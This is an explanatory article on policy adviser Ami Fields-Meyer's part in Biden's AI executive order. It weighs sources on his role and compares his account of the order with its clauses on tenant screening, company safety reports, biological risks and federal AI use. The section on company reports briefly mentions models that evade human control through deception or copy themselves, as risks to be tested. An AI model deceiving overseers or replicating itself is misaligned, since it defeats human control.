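# Ami Fields-Meyer and the Biden executive order on artificial intelligence

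## Who Fields-Meyer is and how the executive order came about

Ami Fields-Meyer is an American policy adviser who worked in the White House from 2021 to 2024, later for Vice President Kamala Harris. He worked on Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main means of governing artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it a little under fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

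The order, which the White House (2023) published under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with eight principles, which cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. It then defines some terms and assigns federal agencies a long series of tasks, many with deadlines.

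### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, although lawyers widely accept that the power exists. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if the president draws on a power the office already holds, either directly under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it by law. An order therefore does not create a statute. The president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, a limit to which the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives some emphasis.

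Most of the executive order Biden signed in October 2023 consists of instructions that give a named official a task and usually a deadline. The secretary of commerce, for instance, had 270 days to establish guidelines for developing safe AI systems, working through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The guidelines' stated aim was to promote consensus standards in industry. The order defines "agency" to exclude independent regulators, so these instructions did not apply to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

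Executive orders are hard to credit to a single person because many people usually shape the text, and an adviser who proposed a measure may not have written its final wording. Under a procedure that President Kennedy laid down in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies operate. OMB circulates it to the agencies with an interest in the subject, which send back comments and often argue over the exact wording. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comment are common. Lawyers at the Justice Department then review the text, and the White House staff secretary checks that the relevant offices support it before it goes to the president, who seldom takes part in the drafting. Presidents have skipped these steps for some important orders.

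A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule that federal contractors must tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Eric Gastfriend, the head of an advocacy group, told O'Brien and Parvini (2025) that agencies had frozen work on the Biden administration's AI policies within days of Trump's repeal of the AI order.

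Some of what agencies do under an executive order is harder to undo. An agency that has used its own legal powers to issue a final regulation has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw it, as an analyst pointed out to Defense One (2024) when repeal was still a campaign promise. Guidance and reports can be withdrawn without that process. Trump himself has since signed an executive order on oversight of AI, in June 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*.

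### His career in AI policy

Fields-Meyer came to technology from domestic policy and politics. He had been a speechwriter and strategist for civil rights organisations and political candidates, and had worked in Los Angeles City Hall, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography, *Ami Fields-Meyer*. Alondra Nelson, his superior at the White House, recalled in a tribute that he had also worked on the COVID-19 pandemic, poverty and homelessness (Boston Global Forum, *World Leader in AIWS Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer*, 2024). She said this work led him to see technology policy as part of housing, health and economic policy, not as a separate technical field.

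His first White House post was at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates agencies' work in those areas. Nelson, a social scientist, had been there since the first day of the administration as deputy director for a new Science and Society Division. The division's work included scientific integrity and fair access to new technologies, according to the White House (2022), which put her in charge of OSTP in February 2022. She left government a year later.

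Accounts of his job there differ a little. The Boston Global Forum's *Ami Fields-Meyer, former Senior Policy Advisor at The White House* (2024) describes him as Nelson's chief of staff while she led OSTP, which could easily be read as chief of staff of the whole office. Marc Aidinoff held that post, followed in November 2022 by Asad Ramzanali, as the White House (2022) announced. The White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) lists Fields-Meyer as chief of staff of the Science and Society Division and gives a colleague, Joseph Waldow, the same title. Most likely, he was Nelson's chief of staff in the division she had built and stayed her aide while she ran the larger office.

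It is less clear when he moved to Harris's staff, and therefore which office he worked in while officials drafted the order. Axios reported in July 2024 that he had been her senior policy adviser, working on AI questions that included civil liberties, deepfakes and consumer protection, and had previously been at OSTP. He was still on the OSTP list four weeks before the signing. Within days of the signing he was in London with Harris for her speech on AI, according to *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (Nelson and Fields-Meyer, 2024), which he wrote with his former superior. He may have changed offices in October 2023, or worked for Harris while formally on OSTP's staff, or the list may have been out of date.

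Fields-Meyer left the White House in the spring of 2024 and then became a non-resident senior fellow at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of the Ash Center at the Harvard Kennedy School. In *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People*, he set out his plan to develop technology policies during the fellowship that start from the needs of consumers, workers and communities.

### From the Blueprint to the signing

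Biden's officials presented the order as one step in a longer effort. In an interview for the Alliance for Innovative Regulation (2024), Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official, began her account of the order's origins with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

OSTP had announced that project in October 2021 and published the result on 4 October 2022, according to the EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), a notice from a privacy advocacy group. Nelson led the work. The Blueprint is a set of five protections that people should have when an automated system affects them:

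- The system should be safe and effective.
- It should not discriminate. The Blueprint's term is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment of people by an automated system on grounds such as race, sex or disability.
- It should respect the privacy of personal data.
- People should know that a system is in use and get an explanation of what it does.
- A human being should be available to review and correct the outcome when the system fails.

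The Blueprint had no legal force. In the White House disclaimer *About this Document*, OSTP described it as a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and that neither the public nor federal agencies had to follow. OSTP also acknowledged that notice might be inappropriate in some police work. The Blueprint did supply a lasting vocabulary and set of cases. A year later, Biden cited it by name in the order's civil rights principle as one of the steps his administration would build on.

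Early in 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. On 16 February Biden signed Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, which made one part of the Blueprint's programme an instruction to agencies. Mulligan (2023), in *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, described the order as directing agencies to root out bias in AI and to look for ways to involve the government's civil rights experts in decisions about technology.

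By then the public release of ChatGPT, in November 2022, had drawn attention to general-purpose models from a handful of companies. Officials now had to think about these as well as the automated systems covered by the Blueprint, which affect people's rights and opportunities and include software for screening tenants or job applicants. On 4 May 2023 Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of four of the companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The president's chief of staff, his national security adviser and the heads of his domestic and economic policy staffs also attended (White House, 2023), which showed that AI was no longer a matter for the science office alone.

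The invitation stated that Biden expected companies to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023). Participants at the meeting discussed openness about how the systems work, ways of testing them, and security against attack. Officials also pressed the companies to comply with the Blueprint and the NIST framework, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). The meeting produced no obligations, but it made testing before release central to the administration's dealings with the industry, alongside the older concern with discrimination.

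Harris also kept up that older concern, meeting consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July 2023, including Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance and Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of trade unions. She and the leaders agreed that the country urgently needed more work on safeguards in line with the Blueprint, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders on AI*.

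On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), they promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity. The Blueprint had never produced specific commitments from named firms. But these were only promises, and companies outside the group had not made them. In its announcement, *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also said that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

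Biden signed the order three months later in the East Room, with Nelson and Fields-Meyer in the audience. It covered both lines of work, with one principle on safety testing and another on civil rights. As TIME later explained, it also required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. That requirement went well beyond the July promises. For most other matters, Biden relied on agencies' existing powers.

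### Acting without Congress

Nelson and Fields-Meyer wrote that the administration used an executive order because it was acting "in want of leadership from Congress". Similarly, Chakravorti wrote in *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* that Congress had done "precious little" about AI while the White House set the policy. An executive order was also practical because a president can issue one without waiting for a bill to pass, and in 2023 the technology was advancing faster than legislation.

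Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought this got the history backwards. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that support for legislation had been growing in both parties until the order "quickly politicized this issue". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

Congress was already working on AI when Biden signed the order, and the White House had not given up on legislation. According to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* (2023), the Senate was in the middle of a series of forums on AI, with two more due on 1 November, and Biden had arranged to meet Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and members of both parties the day after the signing to discuss a law. By the following July, more than 80 AI bills were before Congress, but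 TIME thought it unlikely that any would soon become law.

That outcome would be expected if Thierer is right, but also if Congress was never going to act quickly. The 2024 Republican platform's pledge to repeal the order is better evidence for his account, since it shows that the order had become a partisan issue within nine months. Voters seem to have been less divided. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute that June, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over a race to build extremely powerful systems first. But the question was about the pace of development, and respondents who wanted caution might still have disliked Biden's approach.

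## What the record shows about his part in the order

The most specific public claim about Fields-Meyer's work on the executive order is in his contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication about technology and democracy. According to the biography, he led the development of the order's measures "to protect vulnerable people from tech harms", secured more than $200 million in philanthropic commitments for public-interest technology, and helped negotiate "the first international AI agreement". Contributors usually supply these biographies themselves, so this is probably his own account. The biography is undated and does not identify the measures, the foundations or the agreement.

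Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on AI at the White House's National Economic Council, told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024) that the order was about 88 pages long on legal paper. Fields-Meyer's biography claims only that he led the development of the parts that protect vulnerable people. He might have drafted those parts, or he might have collected proposals and won the agencies' agreement while other people wrote the wording.

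Later biographies leave out the order but make broader claims. For a 2026 event, the National Fair Housing Alliance introduced him as having led policy initiatives "related to" civil rights, consumer protection and technology. According to the guest note for a 2026 Ash Center podcast, *How to Be a Dissident in an Age of Fear*, he led US policy on all three. The podcast's version is hard to take literally, because several more senior people in the White House were responsible for those subjects.

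The best independent support for the claim in his biography is a July 2024 Axios report that he played "a key role in AI policy" on Harris's staff. The subjects Axios listed for him, such as consumer protection, fit that claim well. But Axios did not say who had described his role, or connect it to the order.

At Fields-Meyer's White House farewell in the spring of 2024, his colleague Ike Irby, Harris's deputy domestic policy adviser, also praised his work and spoke about the effect it would have on American and international AI governance. Irby was well placed to know, but the only surviving account of his remarks is a sentence in Alondra Nelson's tribute, which the Boston Global Forum republished, and people are generous at farewells. Nelson herself remembers Fields-Meyer still at his desk late at night, but she left government before officials began on the order, so she is probably recalling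 earlier work such as the Blueprint.

Fields-Meyer quite likely worked on the order's civil rights and consumer protections. His biography is the only source for the claim that he led this work.

### Other people who worked on the order

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, probably had the widest responsibility for the order. He oversaw national AI policy in that job, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. That source is another contributor biography, but Reed's rank makes the claim easier to believe, and he was the official who spoke on the record to reporters when the order came out. He told them Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by the technology.

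Fortune (2023) reported that Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office on the Thursday before the signing to review and finalise the text. They had planned to meet for 30 minutes but met for 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war between Israel and Hamas. His cabinet and his council of science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. A White House official told ABC News that Biden was involved throughout the drafting. That would be unusual for a president, and officials had an obvious reason to present him as engaged, but the long final meeting suggests that he did more than sign the order.

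Barack Obama also contributed, speaking to AI companies, advocacy groups and academic researchers to inform the administration's approach, one of his aides told ABC News. He advised Reed, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan on the order, according to The Blaze's summary of an NBC News report.

Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP and Biden's science adviser, was involved from early on. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new AI systems could do. Levy's WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), presented this demonstration as the start of the process that led to the order. By August she was helping to guide the government's approach to AI safeguards, partly by seeking large technology companies' cooperation, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards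 against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023).

Prabhakar later singled out the order's AI talent surge, a drive to recruit people with AI skills into federal agencies, as something she was "particularly passionate about" (Hendrix, 2024, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*). The order made her partly responsible for the drive, so her enthusiasm does not show that she proposed it. Still, she is one of the few officials to have publicly linked herself to a particular part of the text.

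AI was a large part of two other advisers' jobs. Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown University professor, became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In a podcast interview on Audioboom a year later, he counted the order among the year's achievements. Kelly's duties covered financial regulation and the effects of technology, including AI, on the domestic economy. Her work overlapped with Fields-Meyer's more than anyone else's did. In her interview, she talked about discrimination by lenders and landlords, and about criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money.

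Kelly did not claim to have written any of the clauses on those subjects. At least two advisers in different offices were working on consumer protection and AI, and each may reasonably have felt they were leading. In a White House biography, "led" often means only that someone was the main person on a subject within their own office.

### How a vice-presidential adviser could influence the text

A vice president cannot issue an executive order, and her staff cannot instruct a federal agency, so an adviser to Harris who wanted a particular clause would have had to persuade other people. He could have suggested a task to the officials who held the draft, found an agency with the legal power to carry it out, and commented on new versions. If that failed, he could have asked Harris to raise the matter with Biden or the White House chief of staff.

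Biden's instructions would have helped. According to Kelly, his directive was "to pull every lever" the federal government had, so someone who knew housing or benefits policy could be useful by pointing to a power that an agency already held but had not yet applied to AI.

Fields-Meyer's biography does not specify which job he held when he developed the measures, so he may have done some of this work before he moved to Harris's staff. If he worked on them at OSTP, his influence is easier to explain, because that office, which Prabhakar ran, had a recognised role in AI policy.

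It is also unclear how much influence Harris's office had on the order. Two people with direct knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that her office had been a leader in getting the voluntary commitments from AI companies (*Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach*). Zients had told the New York Times that the commitments were Harris's idea. One of FedScoop's sources added that she pursued them while "helping build a more comprehensive approach to AI", which may refer to the order.

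Matt Mittelsteadt, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was more doubtful. He told FedScoop that it was "not necessarily entirely clear" which part of the administration's AI work was Harris's, and pointed out that Biden did not seem to have formally put her in charge of it. He thought she had probably met the company bosses because she already knew Silicon Valley. All these people were speaking in the summer of 2024, when Harris had just become the likely Democratic nominee for president and her allies had a strong reason to play up her record. Mittelsteadt did not have that motive, but he was judging as an outsider.

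Harris's meeting with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders on 12 July 2023 shows one way her office could affect the order. Ten leaders attended, along with Prabhakar, the domestic policy adviser Neera Tanden and Jen Klein, the director of the Gender Policy Council. According to the White House, the visitors described older people targeted by AI-enabled scams, women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers were monitoring them. Harris said the country did not have to pick between innovation and protecting people, calling that a "false choice".

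Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, came with a list of requests, which CDT (2023) published. She was worried that the excitement over generative AI, and over the long-term risks of very capable models, would distract officials from harms that were already happening. She asked for:

- a policy, based on the Blueprint, for all the AI that federal agencies buy, use or fund
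- a directive on discrimination in federal programmes and in programmes that receive federal money
- possible further directives, including one on the software that federal contractors use to hire and manage workers
- more guidance and enforcement from agencies in the industries they oversee

Some of this closely resembles what Biden announced in October. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he promised clear guidance for landlords, federal contractors and federal programmes on preventing bias in AI tools, and said he had done this "with the help of civil rights leaders here today". He thanked Harris for her leadership but named none of the staff who had worked on the text.

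The resemblance suggests that some of the protections credited to Fields-Meyer began as requests from outside government. His claim could still be true, since much of a policy adviser's job is turning requests into instructions that agencies can carry out. The protections also may not have originated at the July meeting, since advocacy groups had been making similar requests for some time and the Blueprint already addressed many of the same issues.

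There is no evidence that Fields-Meyer organised the meeting. Neither CDT nor the White House lists him as an attendee, but he may have attended, because CDT mentions other senior staff without naming them.

### London, the foundations and the international agreement

The other two claims in his biography probably relate at least partly to Harris's trip to Britain, where she represented the United States at a summit on AI safety. She gave a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

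MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters, in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks*, that Vice President Harris called for action on the whole range of AI's dangers. People who worry about advanced AI often call threats to humanity as a whole "existential." The vice president argued that harms already taking place are also "existential" for those who suffer them. David E. Harris, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told FedScoop that few leaders had linked present and future harms so effectively.

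Neither Fields-Meyer nor anyone else has publicly said that he worked on the speech. He may have, since its argument fits his interests, he was at the embassy that day, and he had once been a speechwriter.

On the same day, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. They included the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*. The money was meant to protect democracy and rights, fund innovation in the public interest, help workers, make AI more transparent and accountable, and support international rules.

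The sum and purpose both match his biography, so this is almost certainly what it refers to. The money came from private donors and was not part of the order. It is unclear how much of the money was new. The White House said the foundations "have collectively committed" the $200 million and were forming a network to coordinate "new philanthropic giving", but the total could include grants they had already planned. It is also hard to check whether Fields-Meyer secured the commitments, because the announcement does not name the officials who dealt with the foundations.

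The "first international AI agreement" could refer to any of several documents. On the London trip, Harris announced that 30 other countries had endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the US had issued that February. Governments signed another declaration at the summit. At the signing ceremony for the executive order, Biden had praised the G7, a group of large rich democracies, for the "first-ever international code of conduct" on developing AI. Prabhakar used almost the same words for a UN General Assembly resolution that the US proposed and, as she remembered it, 122 other countries co-sponsored.

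Fields-Meyer was working in the White House for most or all of this period and could have helped with any of the four. He seems most likely to have helped with the documents Harris dealt with in London, because he was with her there. None of the four is a binding treaty, so "agreement" is a loose term for them, and whether any of them was the "first" depends on what one counts.

### His own accounts

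Fields-Meyer does not seem to have publicly described a draft of the order, a dispute over it or the writing of any clause. His July 2024 article with Nelson covers what the administration did, not how officials drafted the order. The two mention attending the signing, but that is weak evidence of having worked on the text, because the guests included members of Congress, business leaders and campaigners, and Nelson had left government more than eight months earlier.

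That summer he also wrote to FedScoop that Harris had secured the companies' commitments and "led initiatives to empower patients, tenants, and small businesses in the AI age". Some of these initiatives may well be the measures his biography credits to him. Aides customarily credit the politician they work for, especially during an election campaign, so the two accounts do not really conflict.

His talks and interviews add little. At a Harvard conference in April 2024, he spoke about AI as a form of power and about the conflict between companies' incentives and democratic values, according to the Boston Global Forum's summary. On the Are We There Yet podcast *Water, Electricity, Gas, Artificial Intelligence*, the hosts introduced him as having worked on the Blueprint and did not mention the order.

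By 2026 he was mostly talking about political dissent, the subject of *On Courage*, a guide he and the journalist Julia Angwin based on interviews with more than 100 people around the world. On the Ash Center's podcast he discussed disagreement inside the Biden administration over the war in Gaza. He had decided not to resign, and had organised with colleagues whose jobs were also unconnected to the war to press their superiors for a different policy. By his own account they did not get the outcomes they wanted. So he is willing to talk about internal arguments, at least on a matter of conscience. Neither host asked him about the executive order.

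## How his account of the order compares with its text

Fields-Meyer's fullest description of the order is a few paragraphs in the July 2024 article he wrote with Nelson. The article appeared a week after the Republicans pledged to repeal the order. Both authors wanted to save the order, so they had reason to describe it generously.

Nelson and Fields-Meyer described the order as having four aims. It put workers first by studying AI's effect on jobs and giving workers a say in how the technology arrives. It helped small firms, startups and workers gain a foothold in the industry. It encouraged federal agencies to use AI responsibly to improve public services. And, "more consequentially", it told agencies to use the powers they already had against AI harms "both current and looming". Their example of a current harm was software that landlords use to screen tenants, and their example of a looming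 one was AI that could help someone engineer dangerous biological materials.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) includes clauses supporting all four aims, but they vary a lot in how binding they are. Officials had to do what the order said they "shall" do, but a body that "is encouraged to" act could decline. The deadlines ran from the day of signing.

| Aim in the article | Task in the order | Who | Verb | Deadline |
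|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Report on AI's effects on the labour market | Council of Economic Advisers | shall | 180 days |
| Workers | Publish principles and best practices for employers | Labor Department | shall | 180 days |
| Competition | Use existing powers to promote competition in AI | Agencies making AI policy | shall | none |
| Competition | Consider using its powers to keep the AI market fair | Federal Trade Commission | is encouraged to | none |
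| Public services | Issue guidance on federal agencies' use of AI | OMB | shall | 150 days |
| Current harms | Issue guidance on tenant screening | Housing department | shall | 180 days |
| Current harms | Issue guidance on tenant screening | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | is encouraged to | 180 days |
| Current harms | Issue guidance on bias in federal contractors' hiring software | Labor Department | shall | 365 days |
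| Looming harms | Require reports from developers of powerful models | Commerce Department | shall | 90 days |
| Looming harms | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | OSTP | shall | 180 days |

The article is right about research on jobs, but its claim that the order placed workers "at the table" is weaker. That phrase comes from the order's statement of principles, which promises all workers a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining. The clauses that assign tasks required the labor secretary to consult unions and workers, as she saw fit, while writing the principles for employers. Other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging people to adopt those principles in their programmes, but no employer had to consult anyone. The labor department also had to issue guidance reminding employers who monitor staff with AI of their existing legal duty to pay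 for all hours worked.

The order gave small firms modest footholds. It required the Small Business Administration to favour AI training when awarding up to $2 million in prize money, and to check whether its loan programmes could cover the cost of adopting AI. It also required the Commerce Department to make room for startups in the semiconductor programmes that Congress had funded in 2022. Apart from some training, a foothold for workers is harder to find. Here too the article seems to follow the statement of principles, which mentions opportunities for "small businesses, workers, and entrepreneurs".

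Nelson and Fields-Meyer also wrote that the order "ordered" agencies to use their existing powers. That is accurate for cabinet departments. The health department, for example, had 180 days to publish a plan on how states use algorithms to run its benefit programmes, covering checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. But much of the government's power over fraud, lending and unfair business practices belongs to independent regulators, which Biden only encouraged to act. "Ordered" is least accurate for consumer protection, which was one of Fields-Meyer's subjects.

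The order addressed some of the harms in the article only by requiring a report and guidance. The authors warned that without the order, a teenage girl victimized by deepfake nudes would be on her own. The order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on several topics, including ways to stop AI from producing such images, and then more time to write guidance. Neither would have given her a remedy. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or anyone else.

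### Tenant screening, from clause to guidance

Tenant screening is a good test of the article's main claim because the authors chose the example and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did what Biden told it to do.

The order's civil rights principle mentions housing as an area where AI has deepened discrimination. A later clause required the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to issue "additional guidance" on how tenant screening can violate the Fair Housing Act and other laws, including through the use of criminal records, eviction records and credit information. The guidance also had to cover targeted advertising of housing and credit. The deadline, 180 days after the order, was Saturday 27 April 2024. HUD dated its two guidance documents Monday 29 April and released them on 2 May.

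HUD's tenant-screening guidance (2024) described an industry of hundreds of companies that together earn about a billion dollars a year. A company typically feeds an applicant's details into software that searches court and credit records, then sends the landlord a report, often with a score or a recommendation. The court records tend to include eviction cases whatever their outcome, so a tenant who won in court may still look like a risk. Some systems may also derive their screening criteria from data. A developer can train a model on records of people who were and were not evicted, then use the traits it links to eviction to judge new applicants. Companies disclose little about how their screening works, and a rejected applicant may never learn the reason.

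HUD's legal position was that the Fair Housing Act applies whatever technology a landlord uses. A landlord who hands screening to an outside company remains responsible for the result. The screening company can also be liable if its report played a substantial part in the landlord's final decision. A policy can be illegal even without intent to discriminate if it harms a protected group more than others and has no adequate justification, a principle lawyers call disparate impact.

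HUD based the guidance on the Act, its own regulations and earlier court decisions, and made no new law. In two of those decisions, courts had accepted that screening companies could be liable. In one of the two cases, the court found after a trial that the plaintiff had not proved the company made housing unavailable. HUD acknowledged that result in a footnote, so the guidance left open how easily a tenant could win.

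The order contributed a deadline and a public statement of the government's view, addressed to screening companies as well as landlords. HUD may have issued this guidance even without the order. Its press release (HUD, 2024) presented the guidance as a response to the order but added that it also fulfilled a commitment in the administration's earlier Blueprint for a Renters Bill of Rights. The order probably made the guidance come sooner and gave AI a bigger place in it.

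It is unclear whether the tenant-screening guidance is still in force. According to *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, an article by Beverly and Howard for a landlords' trade association, HUD told its fair housing staff on 16 September 2025 to put all their resources into the cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, and rescinded any guidance that did not fit. That could easily include the tenant-screening guidance, which relies partly on disparate impact. But HUD left it out when it named the documents it was withdrawing. *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025), a memo dated 17 September, lists the advertising guidance that HUD had issued alongside it, but not the tenant-screening guidance. It is also missing from HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published in April,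 and from a July notice withdrawing 13 more documents, which *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) reproduces in full.

The guidance may therefore still be in effect, but it has lost much of its practical force. HUD has withdrawn the guidance on criminal records that this guidance cited in support, and is steering its investigators away from disparate impact. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that HUD has also proposed deleting its own test for disparate impact claims and leaving the question to the courts. The Fair Housing Act has not changed, and HUD's April notice confirms that people can still sue within two years. A renter turned down by biased software can go to court, as she could before Biden signed the order, but she should expect less help from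 the government.

### Company reports and biological risks

The safety clauses made the order's most direct demands on private companies. They gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined this as a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security. His examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards for its users.

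Companies had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm, and what they had done to reduce the risks it revealed

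Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run for specified dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons or copy itself.

Biden set a temporary threshold for which models counted, which the commerce secretary could replace. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. One test for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes. Real training would take longer because clusters do not run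 at their theoretical maximum.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data shows that officials did not think the amount of computation was all that mattered.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden justified the reports as a way to ensure that safe and reliable AI would be available for defence and critical infrastructure. This also used existing authority, though in a much less familiar way than applying housing law to landlords. A company had to report its test results, but the clauses gave the government no power to license a model or block its release, even if the results were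 alarming.

Nelson and Fields-Meyer did not mention the reporting duty, although it was one of the strongest measures they could have cited against looming harms. They may have thought tenant screening and biological weapons would mean more to voters than reports to the Commerce Department. Both had also worked mainly on rights and consumer protection. The omission makes the order look a little more like an application of familiar laws than it was.

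The order had separate clauses on the biological danger they did mention. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study biological risks. OSTP had to create a framework encouraging companies that sell made-to-order DNA and similar materials to check the sequences and the customers. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life sciences research had to require recipients of their funding to buy these materials from companies that followed the framework.

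This fits the article's description well. Biden used research grants, which the government already controlled, to put pressure on suppliers without directly ordering them to do anything. The weakness is that a laboratory without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that did no checks.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The article understates what the order did on public services. It refers to "encouraging" agencies to lead by example, but Biden told OMB to set minimum requirements for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB issued them in memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the signing.

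*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the memo with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and shows that the memo drew heavily on it. Both documents use nearly the same words to say that they apply to systems that affect civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services, and some of their sentences on testing are identical. OMB could have relied more on NIST's risk framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but it followed the Blueprint in naming the harms that agencies had to prevent. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she has an interest in the connection, but anyone can check the matching text.

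It also links the memo indirectly to Fields-Meyer. He, Nelson and Friedler wrote the White House blog post introducing the Blueprint, but the post does not show that he worked on the memo. Harris announced a draft of the memo during her London trip, so officials must have started on it before the signing. Two laws, passed in 2020 and 2022, also required OMB to produce such guidance, so the order was not the memo's only source.

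M-24-10 called AI "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. AI was "safety-impacting" if it significantly affected things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB listed uses that agencies should presume to be covered, including risk assessments in law enforcement, control of access to benefits, and software to detect student cheating.

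For both types, an agency had to assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it once in use and train the staff who operated it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for and reduce discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision, and offer human review and a way to opt out, though some of these duties applied only where practicable. If a system did not meet the requirements by 1 December 2024, the agency had to stop using it.

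This is much closer to the protection the article promised. One of its examples was a disabled veteran whose benefits an algorithm had wrongly cut. Under M-24-10, such a veteran could expect to be told that the decision had gone against him and, in most cases, to have a person review it. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025.

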